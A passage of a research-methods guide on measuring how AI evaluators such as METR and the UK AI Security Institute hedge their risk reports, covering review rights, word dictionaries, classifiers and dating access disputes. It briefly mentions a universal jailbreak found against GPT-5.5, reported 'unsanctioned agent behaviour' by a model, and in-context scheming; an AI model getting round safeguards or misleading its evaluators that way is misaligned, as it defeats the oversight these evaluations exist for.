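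| Study of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

In May 2026, METR described the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report* as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required approval. Five weeks later, its GPT-5.6 Sol report needed OpenAI's approval again. A researcher therefore has to record review rights separately for each report, rather than pick one date when METR became free to publish.

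A single report may also describe its review in more than one place. In the main text of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR states that OpenAI's staff had to review and approve the report. In a footnote, METR added that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information, not judge conclusions about risk. METR wrote that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

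The collector should make separate entries for the developer's formal power over the report, any informal limit on that power and how the developer reportedly used it. Outsiders could check the formal power if they saw the contract, but they would have to take the parties' word for the other two. A review right can affect a report even if the developer never asks for a change, because authors may word a draft differently if they know the company's lawyers will read it.

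METR's GPT-5 report of August 2025 also had a note on independence. In his forum comment, Sato denied any effect on conclusions or tone, and he described what METR removed more specifically than such notes usually do. He listed details and specific language from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. A collector who finds a list like this can record what kind of material is missing, which is more informative than entering only "yes" under redactions.

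The terms for Claude Opus 5.5 were different in kind. METR (2026) wrote the first draft under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the version in Anthropic's system card. A right to edit lets a developer propose a milder sentence instead of only deleting one, as it could with a right to redact. METR could presumably have refused to sign, but readers of the final text cannot tell who worded a particular sentence. Researchers should mark this report as jointly worded and count it once, even though both METR and Anthropic published it.

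From late 2026 the terms are easier to find. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic described three tiers of access for evaluators. Only those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions from the others, who may challenge the redactions in public. METR is in the top tier, and six of its staff have office space and access to internal systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

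METR and SecureBio are writing about the same developer in the same period under different review rights, which gives researchers a better comparison than the labels on METR's list. The comparison is imperfect because the two organisations study different dangers and Anthropic decided who went into which tier.

Apollo announced the terms of its work at OpenAI before publishing any findings. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

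The attestation rule could affect how much a report hedges. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard often fails, OpenAI declines to attest to it, and Apollo's own tests are inconclusive. Apollo could then publish only the weaker claim that its tests support. Because the terms are already public, a researcher can fill in this part of the record before the reports appear, so that their wording doesn't influence the entries.

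### Preparing the text

Evaluators sometimes revise reports they have published on the web, so the collector should save a copy of every version. A hash helps to tell the versions apart. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. Researchers who publish their hashes let others check that they have identical files. Calculating separate hashes for the original file and the extracted text is useful because a new menu on a web page changes the file but not the report's text.

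METR published both the original and the updated version of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, each with an appendix explaining the differences. This is unusually helpful, since an organisation could easily have replaced the old file. Other revisions happen before publication, so the collector has no earlier version to save. In its October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) wrote that both Anthropic's report and its own review went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged drafts and evidence. A criticism could disappear during such exchanges because Anthropic objected to it or because Anthropic fixed the problem. The collector should save the developer's document along with the review, to see what the evaluator was responding to.

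The next step is to remove boilerplate, the standard text that recurs across reports. METR's pages include menus, a citation and sometimes a note on independence. The note's main sentences are identical in the reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such passages can distort a count, especially in short documents. The GPT-5.6 Sol report has about 900 words, and the note and its footnote take up roughly 235 of them. In the footnote, METR wrote "we think" twice and "we expect" once, each time about the arrangement with OpenAI rather than the model. Counting all three as hedges would add about 3.3 per 1,000 words to the report's hedge rate, while the same footnote would add only 0.5 in a 6,000-word report. A researcher who left the footnote in could find that METR hedges more in short reports only because the footnote makes up more of their text. The note should still go into the record,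 since it is the best evidence of who had a review right.

Text that originated with the developer needs the same care. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report includes a table of assurances from OpenAI, among them "There is no known evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results." METR wrote that it assumed the assurances were true and had not independently verified them. A program that counted OpenAI's firm wording as METR's prose would make METR look more certain than it was. Extracts from a model's reasoning cause a similar problem, because a model's "maybe" is not evidence of the evaluator's confidence. The researcher should store both kinds of passage separately and note where each came from.

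The remaining text should be split into summary, results and limitations. Authors hedge more in some parts of a report than in others, so the overall hedge rate depends partly on how long each part is. Suppose a report has 1,500 words of results with 10 hedges per 1,000 words, and 500 words of limitations with 40 per 1,000. That makes 35 hedges in 2,000 words, or 17.5 per 1,000 overall. The next year, the evaluator writes just as firmly in each part but expands the limitations to 1,500 words. The report now has 75 hedges in 3,000 words, or 25 per 1,000. This could easily happen in real reports, since the audit card calls for evaluators to report their limitations more fully.

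Headings are only a rough guide to where the parts of a report begin and end. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report has a section called "Ways we could be wrong", but one of METR's frankest admissions comes earlier, in its assessment of the model. METR judged it unlikely that the model could mislead the evaluators significantly without leaving evidence, then added in parentheses that "our evidence is weak". The opening summary mentions a different doubt, that progress might suddenly speed up. A coder who relies on headings will file the admission about weak evidence under results, so it is safer to label each sentence by its function.

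Some reports have only one of the three parts. METR's texts on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are summaries, while its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report has a summary followed by thousands of words of detail. A researcher tracking METR's wording across all three reports should compare only the summaries, even though this excludes most of the longest report.

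## Counting hedges and certainty words

The simplest way to measure hedging is to have a program count how often the words on a fixed list, called a dictionary, occur in a text. The program needs no training, and two researchers who use the same list on the same text will get the same count. Choosing the list is harder, because a word that expresses doubt in one kind of document can be a technical term in another.

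### The Loughran-McDonald lists

Finance researchers used to measure the tone of company filings with a Harvard list of negative words developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the list on 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the words it counted as negative are not usually negative in finance. These include "tax", "cost", "capital" and "vice", which usually appears in filings as part of "vice president". Some of the words can also make a company look pessimistic because of its industry. "Mine" made up over a quarter of the negative count in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines.

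Loughran and McDonald made several lists of their own. For most of them, they looked at every word that occurred in at least 5% of the filings and judged what it usually meant there. Four of the lists are relevant to hedging and tone:

| List | Words in 2011 | Examples | Average per 1,000 words of a filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, depend, uncertain, variability | 12.0 |
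| Weak modal | 27 | could, might, possibly, depending | 4.3 |
| Strong modal | 19 | always, must, will, highest | 2.6 |
| Negative | 2,337 | felony, litigation, misstatement, unanticipated | 13.9 |

Some words are on more than one list, so a researcher who adds the lists' counts together will count those words more than once. For example, "could" is a weak modal word and, according to Theil, Štajner and Stuckenschmidt (2018) in *Word Embeddings-Based Uncertainty Detection in Financial Disclosures*, also an uncertainty word.

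The 2014 edition was about the same size, with 2,355 negative words and 297 uncertainty words according to *Loughran and McDonald Sentiment Word Lists*, part of the documentation for the text-analysis package quanteda. The same page lists 68 strong modal words and no weak ones, which does not match the original lists, so anyone using a packaged copy should check it against the master file, the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*. The master file was at its February 2024 edition when its page was last updated. It shows the year each word joined or left a category. A study should state which edition it used, since the same report can score differently under another one.

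### Turning counts into rates

A long report will usually contain more hedges than a short one, so researchers divide the count by the length of the text. They can do this by word or by sentence:

- hedge rate = 1,000 × hedges ÷ words
- share of hedged sentences = sentences with at least one hedge ÷ all sentences

Suppose a report has 2,000 words in 80 sentences, with 50 hedges spread over 30 of the sentences. Its hedge rate is 25 per 1,000 words and its share of hedged sentences is 37.5%. Adding more hedges to a sentence that already has one raises the hedge rate but doesn't change the share. The share also depends on sentence length, because a long sentence has more room for a hedge. Joining short sentences together can therefore raise the share without adding any hedges.

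A report's hedge rate depends on which words count towards its length. In the University of Notre Dame's *10X Summaries*, a set of word counts for company filings, only words in the master dictionary count towards the total. The dictionary started from a vocabulary without names, acronyms, hyphenated words or British spellings, although Loughran and McDonald have since added words common in filings. Evaluators' reports contain many model names and acronyms. If a report has 20 hedges in 1,000 words, and 100 of those words are names and acronyms missing from the dictionary, its hedge rate is 20 per 1,000 words when every word counts and 22.2 when only dictionary words do. British spellings may also be missing from the dictionary, which could make the UK AI Security Institute appear to hedge slightly more than METR.

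Some researchers also give rare words more weight. In Loughran and McDonald's version, a word that does not occur in a document has a weight of zero, and any other word has this weight:

- weight = [(1 + log *t*) ÷ (1 + log *a*)] × log (*N* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is how often the word occurs in the document, *a* is the average count of the words in that document, *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. The first part stops very frequent words from dominating. "Loss" occurred 1.79 million times in the filings and "aggravates" only ten times, but "loss" is unlikely to matter 179,000 times as much. The second part reduces the weight of words that appear in most documents. With this weighting, even the flawed Harvard list generally gave results similar to those from the new negative list.

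In a small collection, however, the formula can give no weight to the words that matter most. If all 15 of METR's listed model reports contain "may", then *N* ÷ *n* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the weight of "may" is 0. Even if METR doubled its use of the word after a dispute, the weighted score would not change. If only three of the reports contained "tentatively", its multiplier would be log 5, or about 1.6. A study of evaluators should therefore use the unweighted rate as its main measure.

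### Why a finance list misreads evaluators' reports

Theil and colleagues note that the uncertainty list mixes two kinds of words. "May", "probably" and "somewhat" mark imprecise language, while "risk", "volatility" and "anomaly" refer to uncertainty in the world. That mixture may suit a study of share prices, but evaluators' reports are usually about risk, so they can contain many words of the second kind without hedging.

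The executive summary of METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has about 420 words, eight of which are "risk" or "risks". Some of these are in titles and headings, and the rest name the danger under discussion, so none makes METR's wording less certain. But they amount to 19 per 1,000 words, while the average company filing has 12 per 1,000 for the whole uncertainty list. A count based on that list would therefore make METR look more uncertain than a typical company even if the summary contained no real hedges.

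Researchers need to check other words individually. "Predict" appears to be on the uncertainty list, judging from *Text Mining for Uncertainty*, which applied the list to the Unabomber's manifesto. In a report on AI, "predict" may simply describe what a model does or where a trend line leads. A keyword list from the CFIE project (2016) instead classes "predict", "could" and "may" as forward-looking language. "Exposure" also needs checking, since an evaluator might mean a system's exposure to attack or a model's exposure to test answers during training.

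"Could" has at least three uses in evaluators' reports. It can express a possibility, as when METR wrote in its summary that faster research "could also contribute" to the danger. It can make a suggestion, as when METR recommended improvements that Anthropic "could make". It can also describe a demonstrated ability, in a sentence such as "the model could solve nine of the ten tasks", which is a firm finding.

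"Uncertainty" is often a statistical term. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. One sentence on these estimates uses "uncertainty" three times to say that each estimate is quite uncertain, but that errors in different estimates tend to be correlated because they depend on the same set of tasks. A program that counts the word would record three hedges, though METR expresses only one doubt.

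The negative list has similar problems. Its most frequent words in company filings include "claims", "against", "failure", "critical" and "limitations". An evaluator can test a model against a threshold, examine a developer's claims and list the limitations of its own tests without criticising anyone. A "failure" can be good news if a model failed at a dangerous task.

Strong modal words are a poor measure of confidence because "will" can express a promise rather than certainty. For example, METR wrote that it "will publish a further updated review" if Anthropic's changes affected its opinions. Most firm findings contain no booster, so a low count of strong modal words does not show that a report is tentative.

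Negation can also cause miscounts. Loughran and McDonald's program checked whether "not" or one of five similar words came within three words before a positive word. METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Here "not" comes four words before "adequately", so the program would miss the negation if "adequately" were on the positive list.

### Building a list for evaluators' reports

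Stock analysts also write differently from the companies they study, and Palmer, Roeder and Muntermann (2022) built a dictionary for them in *Induction of a sentiment dictionary for financial analyst communication*. They searched 76,951 analyst reports on 30 large American companies from 2009 to 2019 for words and phrases associated with unusual rises or falls in a company's share price around its earnings announcements. They used these to extend a general dictionary. The new dictionary explained the price movements better than other finance dictionaries did. It also matched people's labels for sentences more closely, though a deep-learning classifier trained on financial text came closer still. The dictionary measures tone, so it can't be reused for hedges, but it is a precedent for making a list from one profession's own writing.

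The labels for that dictionary came from share prices. Evaluators' reports have no equivalent, so people have to read the sentences and decide which ones express doubt. They can start with words from existing lists and add phrases they find in a sample of reports. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, expresses doubt with "we cannot rule out", "our evidence is weak" and "not as confident as we'd like to be". Loughran and McDonald's dictionary contains only single words, so it cannot match any of these phrases as a unit.

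The researchers should then read perhaps 30 occurrences of each candidate word in context, or all of them if there are fewer. They can keep words that nearly always express the author's doubt, drop words such as "risk", and write rules for mixed cases. For example, they might count "could" when it describes a possible event but not when it makes a recommendation. They should test the finished list on reports they did not use to build it, and finalize it before comparing reports written before and after any event. Otherwise they may keep the words that produce the shift they expected.

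A program can suggest more words for the list, but a person has to check them. Theil and colleagues expanded the 297-word uncertainty list with word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. They took the 20 closest neighbours of each word. "Certainly" was a neighbour of "probably", because opposites often occur in similar contexts. A plain count using the unchecked list would therefore count a booster as a hedge. An expert cut one expanded list from 4,170 words to 475 by removing unsuitable words.

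Once the list is published, an evaluator could avoid the phrases it counts as hedges. Loughran and McDonald similarly worried that managers would avoid words known to move share prices, and made their lists long partly to make this difficult. Reports published before the list don't have this problem, so the main comparison should use those where possible.

Words also change meaning over time. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* (Zheng, Ng and colleagues, 2024) studied the Loughran-McDonald dictionary in annual reports, conference calls and news, and found that its negative words became less negative. A similar drift seems likely in AI evaluation, a young field whose vocabulary is still settling. If a word usually expressed doubt in 2023 but was used out of routine by 2026, a constant count would hide the change in meaning. One check is to have people label sentences from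 the earliest and latest reports without seeing the dates.

### Trained classifiers

A word list treats every occurrence of a word alike, whereas a trained classifier can use the rest of the sentence. The best-known hand-labelled examples of hedging come from a competition that Farkas, Vincze and colleagues organised for the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, 2010). Two linguists labelled 19,544 sentences from biology papers and 20,745 from Wikipedia, and a chief annotator settled their disagreements. In the test sets, the annotators marked 16% of the biology sentences and 23% of the Wikipedia sentences as uncertain.

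In one of the competition's two tasks, programs sorted sentences into certain and uncertain. In the other, they also had to find the scope of each hedge, which is the part of the sentence it qualifies. Scope matters when one sentence makes two claims. In a sentence at the end of its Anthropic review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but added, with the hedge "we think", that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. The hedge applies only to the criticism, so labelling the whole sentence uncertain would make the agreement look weaker than it was.

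The labels in this collection do not always match those a study of evaluators needs. For Wikipedia, the organisers were looking for "weasel words" such as "clearly" and "obviously", which give an impression of substance without support. A classifier trained on these labels might therefore count Apollo's phrase "clearly capable of in-context scheming" as uncertain. The organisers' examples of hedges in biology include "can", but in an evaluator's report, "the model can copy itself" is a plain statement of a dangerous ability.

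Katerenchuk (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, reported a new top score on the Wikipedia collection with a neural network that used both words and their parts of speech. That score may not carry over to other writing. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) discussed whether classifiers trained on the competition's data could work on different texts, and a study of evaluators' reports would need its own labelled sentences to test this.

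Theil and colleagues provide a sobering set of figures from finance. They trained classifiers on 1,000 sentences from company filings, of which a human annotator had labelled 130 uncertain. With the words on the Loughran-McDonald uncertainty list as its clues, the best classifier had an accuracy of 89.7%. That sounds good until one notices that calling every sentence certain would have been right 87% of the time. Two other measures are more informative:

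- precision, the proportion of flagged sentences that really were uncertain, was 65%
- recall, the proportion of uncertain sentences that the program flagged, was 49%

An expanded, expert-checked list raised precision to 67% and recall to 56%, so the program still missed 44% of the uncertain sentences.

Errors of this size would make a real change look smaller. The share of sentences that a classifier flags depends on its recall and on its false-alarm rate, the proportion of certain sentences that it wrongly flags:

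- flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The precision and recall of the original list imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.9%. If an evaluator's true share of uncertain sentences rose from 13% to 20%, the share measured by the classifier would rise from 9.8% to 12.9%, about three percentage points instead of seven. If recall also differed between early and late reports, the results could show a shift where none had happened. Researchers should therefore measure the classifier's errors separately for each period.

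People don't fully agree on what counts as uncertain either. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of sentences but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Theil and colleagues' annotators reached 0.73 on 100 sentences, and one of them then labelled the other 900 alone. Theil and colleagues cite earlier studies that averaged 0.56 for Wikipedia and 0.61 for debates among American central bankers. Their own annotators disagreed about a sentence saying that a company was "subject to interest rate risk", which refers to uncertainty but states a known risk quite plainly. Annotators of evaluators' reports would face this problem constantly, so they should be told to judge whether the author doubts the claim, not whether the sentence is about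 something uncertain.

Sorting sentences into certain and uncertain also hides how certain each one is. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), by Pei and Jurgens, measures the certainty of a sentence as a whole and of separate aspects of it. Scoring the aspects separately would suit METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, because a single label can't show that METR was surer that there was an acceleration than of its size.

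### When most sentences contain a hedge

Tao and colleagues measured hedging in the reports of online tools that check compliance with the EU AI Act. They took 213 hedge cues from the CoNLL competition and calculated the share of sentences in each tool's reports that contained at least one. The share averaged 65% and ranged from 34% for TÜV Risk Navigator to 92% for Statworx's AI Act Quick Check, whose reports averaged only about three sentences.

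Tao and colleagues note that earlier collections of scientific and Wikipedia text had shares between 13% and 23%, though they warn that these texts serve different purposes. Part of the gap may come from the counting method. In the CoNLL collection, people marked a cue only when it expressed uncertainty in its context, whereas the compliance study's program flagged any sentence that contained one. Farkas and colleagues' examples of cues include "or", which is common in legal writing for reasons unrelated to doubt.

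Sentence length could explain some of the differences between tools. TÜV's tool, which had the lowest share of hedged sentences, averaged about 9 words per sentence, and the tool with the next-lowest share averaged about 10 (average words per report divided by average sentences per report). The European Commission's checker averaged 20 words per sentence, and 83% of its sentences contained a hedge. Anyone comparing evaluators by the share of hedged sentences should also report hedges per 1,000 words.

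A high share is not necessarily a fault. Tao and colleagues warn that some hedging is appropriate, because compliance can depend on facts that a tool does not have. They want a report to give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how knowing it would change the answer. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes close to this standard. It concludes that further development would pose low risk "if trends hold", and names an algorithmic breakthrough and an especially large increase in computing power as events that could break the trend. In a count, this condition is equivalent to an unexplained "may", although readers learn far more from it.

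### Language models as annotators

A researcher can also give a language model the definition of a hedge, a sentence and the text around it, and ask which words weaken the author's commitment to which claim. This might distinguish the different uses of "could" without thousands of labelled examples. But nobody appears to have published accuracy figures for this method on evaluators' reports, and a model that labels hedges accurately in other documents may not do so in these.

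Researchers therefore need to validate the model against human labels. Two people should label a random sample of sentences independently, without seeing the model's answers, the evaluator's name or the date. Researchers can then compare the model's agreement with each person to the agreement between the two people. The sample needs to contain many hedged sentences. If it has 100 and the model finds about half of them, the margin of error on its recall is still roughly ten percentage points either way. A reliability check by language models, like the one in Zhu's study, cannot replace the human labels, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes.

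Language models create some problems that dictionaries do not. A provider may update a model in a way that changes how it labels the same sentence, so researchers should record the exact version and instructions, and label all the reports in one batch. The annotating model may also come from a company that the evaluators criticise. Replacing company and model names with neutral placeholders reduces the chance that this affects the result, and researchers can also check the labels with a second model from another developer.

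Dictionaries, classifiers and language models all need people to label some sentences, but for different purposes. For a dictionary, the labels show which words to keep and how many hedges the list misses. A classifier needs many more labels, because it needs one set for training and another for testing. A language model may need none for training, but its errors are harder to predict. For a few dozen reports, people can probably label every summary by hand and use a program only for the longer sections.

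### Separate rates for alarming and reassuring claims

Because a hedge softens an alarming claim but weakens a reassuring one, the researcher has to divide the text into claims, label each one alarming, reassuring or neither, and calculate two rates:

- alarming hedge rate = 1,000 × hedges in alarming claims ÷ words in alarming claims
- reassuring hedge rate = 1,000 × hedges in reassuring claims ÷ words in reassuring claims

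Two short passages by METR show how this works. At the end of its May 2026 summary, METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. The opening paragraph of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains the phrase "unlikely to pose risks".

| Passage | Claim | Type | Hedge | Words |
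|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic review | On the original evidence, METR would disagree that the risk is very low | Alarming | "likely" | 34 |
| Anthropic review | Newer evidence shows that the model cannot do research in key fields | Reassuring | "indicating" | 43 |
| Anthropic review | The risk is very low | Reassuring | none | 34 |
| Anthropic review | The evidence in Anthropic's report is inadequate | Alarming | "think" | 14 |
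| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks | Reassuring | "unlikely" | 29 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The new model is a low-risk improvement | Reassuring | "believe" | 36 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Further development would pose low risk | Reassuring | "if trends hold" | 36 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The trend could break | Reassuring (as a qualification) | "cannot rule out" | 18 |

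In the Anthropic review, the alarming claims contain two hedges in 48 words, or 41.7 per 1,000 words. The reassuring claims contain one in 77 words, or 13.0 per 1,000. The reassuring claims in the passage on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain four hedges in 119 words, or 33.6 per 1,000. These last figures exclude a sentence that only compares the result with other tests.

METR hedged its criticism of Anthropic more heavily than its reassurance about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but a simple count would make the Anthropic passage look firmer because its overall rate is 24.0. Removing one hedge would make the Anthropic review harsher if "would likely disagree" became "would disagree", but would make the OpenAI report more reassuring if "unlikely to pose risks" became "certain not to pose risks".

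Several of these entries required judgement. "Would" in "would likely disagree" is not counted, because METR was describing a hypothetical in which it had less evidence, and grammar requires the word there. The condition "if trends hold" counts, because nobody knew whether the trends would hold. The hedge in the sentence about breaks in the trend belongs with the reassurance in the previous sentence rather than with alarming claims, because METR was limiting that reassurance and did not say that a break was coming.

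"Unlikely to pose risks" raises a different problem, because METR used it to restate its earlier finding on GPT-5. A strict coder would assign the phrase to the GPT-5 report and count only METR's new conclusions here, which lowers the rate only from 33.6 to 33.3. A count also misses differences in certainty between hedges. A few paragraphs later, METR summarized its GPT-5 assessment again, this time saying it was "very unlikely" that models would reach the dangerous abilities in question without a dramatic break in the trend. Both versions contain one hedge, but "very unlikely" is more reassuring. Coders can capture the difference by also rating each claim's certainty on a scale, for example from 1 for a bare possibility to 5 for a plain assertion.

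The gap between the two rates can be more informative than either rate alone. In the Anthropic passage, the alarming rate is 28.7 higher than the reassuring one. If METR became more cautious about everything, both rates would rise and the gap might stay about the same. If it became gentler towards developers, the gap would widen, because the alarming rate would rise while the reassuring rate stayed level or fell.

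This gap alone is not enough to conclude that METR was protecting Anthropic. The alarming claims total only 48 words, so removing "think" would halve their hedge rate. METR also habitually writes "we think". For a usable estimate, two people would need to code every claim in a report, and preferably in several reports, without knowing which claims came before the event under study.

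## Dating the access disputes, funding changes and staff moves

Before testing whether an evaluator's wording shifted, a researcher needs a list of events that might have shifted it, with the date each event happened and the date outsiders learned of it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first, and the press reported this about a week later. If the institute had published a report on 5 September, its staff would have known about the exclusion but most readers would not. An evaluator that fears a developer can soften its wording as soon as it learns of a dispute, but pressure from donors or politicians usually starts when the news comes out.

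A report's publication date can also mislead, because evaluators may have settled the wording much earlier. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, but the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. According to a German reprint of METR's study of research at Anthropic, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. During that period, Anthropic denied the UK institute access to a model, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Because the assessment overlapped both events, a test of either event's effect should exclude the study.

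### Rules for choosing events

An event is a poor test if the evaluator's own criticism may have caused it. Suppose an evaluator normally uses 30 hedges per 1,000 words in its alarming claims, but publishes one unusually blunt report with only 18, and the annoyed developer refuses it access to the next model. If the following report goes back to 30, the comparison will show a large rise in hedging after the dispute, although the evaluator has only returned to its usual style. Leaving such events out avoids this mistake but also removes the cases most likely to frighten an evaluator, so the researcher should list them separately and study them individually.

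Many events coincide with a new model or a change in what the evaluator has agreed to examine. Either can alter a report's wording for innocent reasons. The researcher can keep these events but should mark them and give more weight to the others.

It also matters who decided to refuse access. A developer that chose to refuse can change its mind, so the evaluator has a reason to please it. If a government asked the developer to refuse, the evaluator would gain much less by softening its language about the developer's models.

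Finally, before reading any reports, the researcher should write down how they expect each event to change the wording. An evaluator that has lost access might soften its criticism to win the access back, or it might become blunter because it has little left to lose. A researcher who has not chosen between these predictions in advance could take almost any change as confirmation.

### Britain's access to American models

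Although the UK institute is a government body, it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

In April 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. The institute could not properly run the tests needed to verify this.

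That was a gap in the evidence, and nothing in Transformer's account shows that OpenAI refused a request. The gap followed from the institute's own work, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after learning of the jailbreak and the changed version still needed checking. Under the rule about criticism, this event belongs on the separate list. It is still worth studying because the institute did test how well GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks. If lost evidence were the only influence, the institute's wording would become more tentative about safeguards but not about cyberattacks.

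The institute's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 looks more like a dispute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Not long before, the institute had published a blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the earlier Mythos 5. A researcher who knew only these two facts might conclude that Anthropic was punishing the institute for the post.

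A good deal of evidence supports a different explanation. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the US had access. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5.

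Nobody has established who decided to deny Britain access to Mythos 5.1. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report, some British officials suspected that the US government had requested this, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment. It also gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's text. Retaliation seems unlikely because every other foreign organisation also lacked access, but it remains possible, so the cautious choice is to exclude this event from the main test and repeat the test with it included.

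On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before the models went to partners.

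It is unclear when the White House made the request. If the policy applied to every new model, it may already have been in force when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, in which case the two exclusions were a single event. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. American testers may have already finished with Astra, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly.

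It is also unclear which models the institute missed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. ITPro reported that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models, but it relied on Politico's account, and neither company had replied to its questions. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The researcher can therefore enter the request as confirmed, but the exclusion from each of the three models only as "reported".

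The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His announcement came 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. An evaluator may publish only one or two reports in that time, and may have written them before the period began.

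The White House's request satisfies the selection rules better than the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 does. It covered two developers, so a quarrel between the institute and one of them is unlikely to have caused it. The request coincided with new models, but METR, an American organisation, did test Claude Opus 5.5 and can serve as a comparison. If the new model warranted more hedging, METR should have hedged more too.

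The institute still has some reason to be tactful when the request comes from a government. The developers could have objected to the request, and the institute will need their cooperation when they release their next models. Ministers in the institute's country had also lobbied Washington to restore access. Asked how durable the agreement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An institute in that position might avoid embarrassing American companies in general. A researcher should therefore expect a weaker effect on the institute's wording, but not rule one out.

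### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how well developers test their models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The agreements could count as a loss or a gain of access, because they gave evaluators less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September, but more than most outside evaluators had ever had.

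Critics focused on how far the arrangements fell short of what was promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow in scope, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may interview (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

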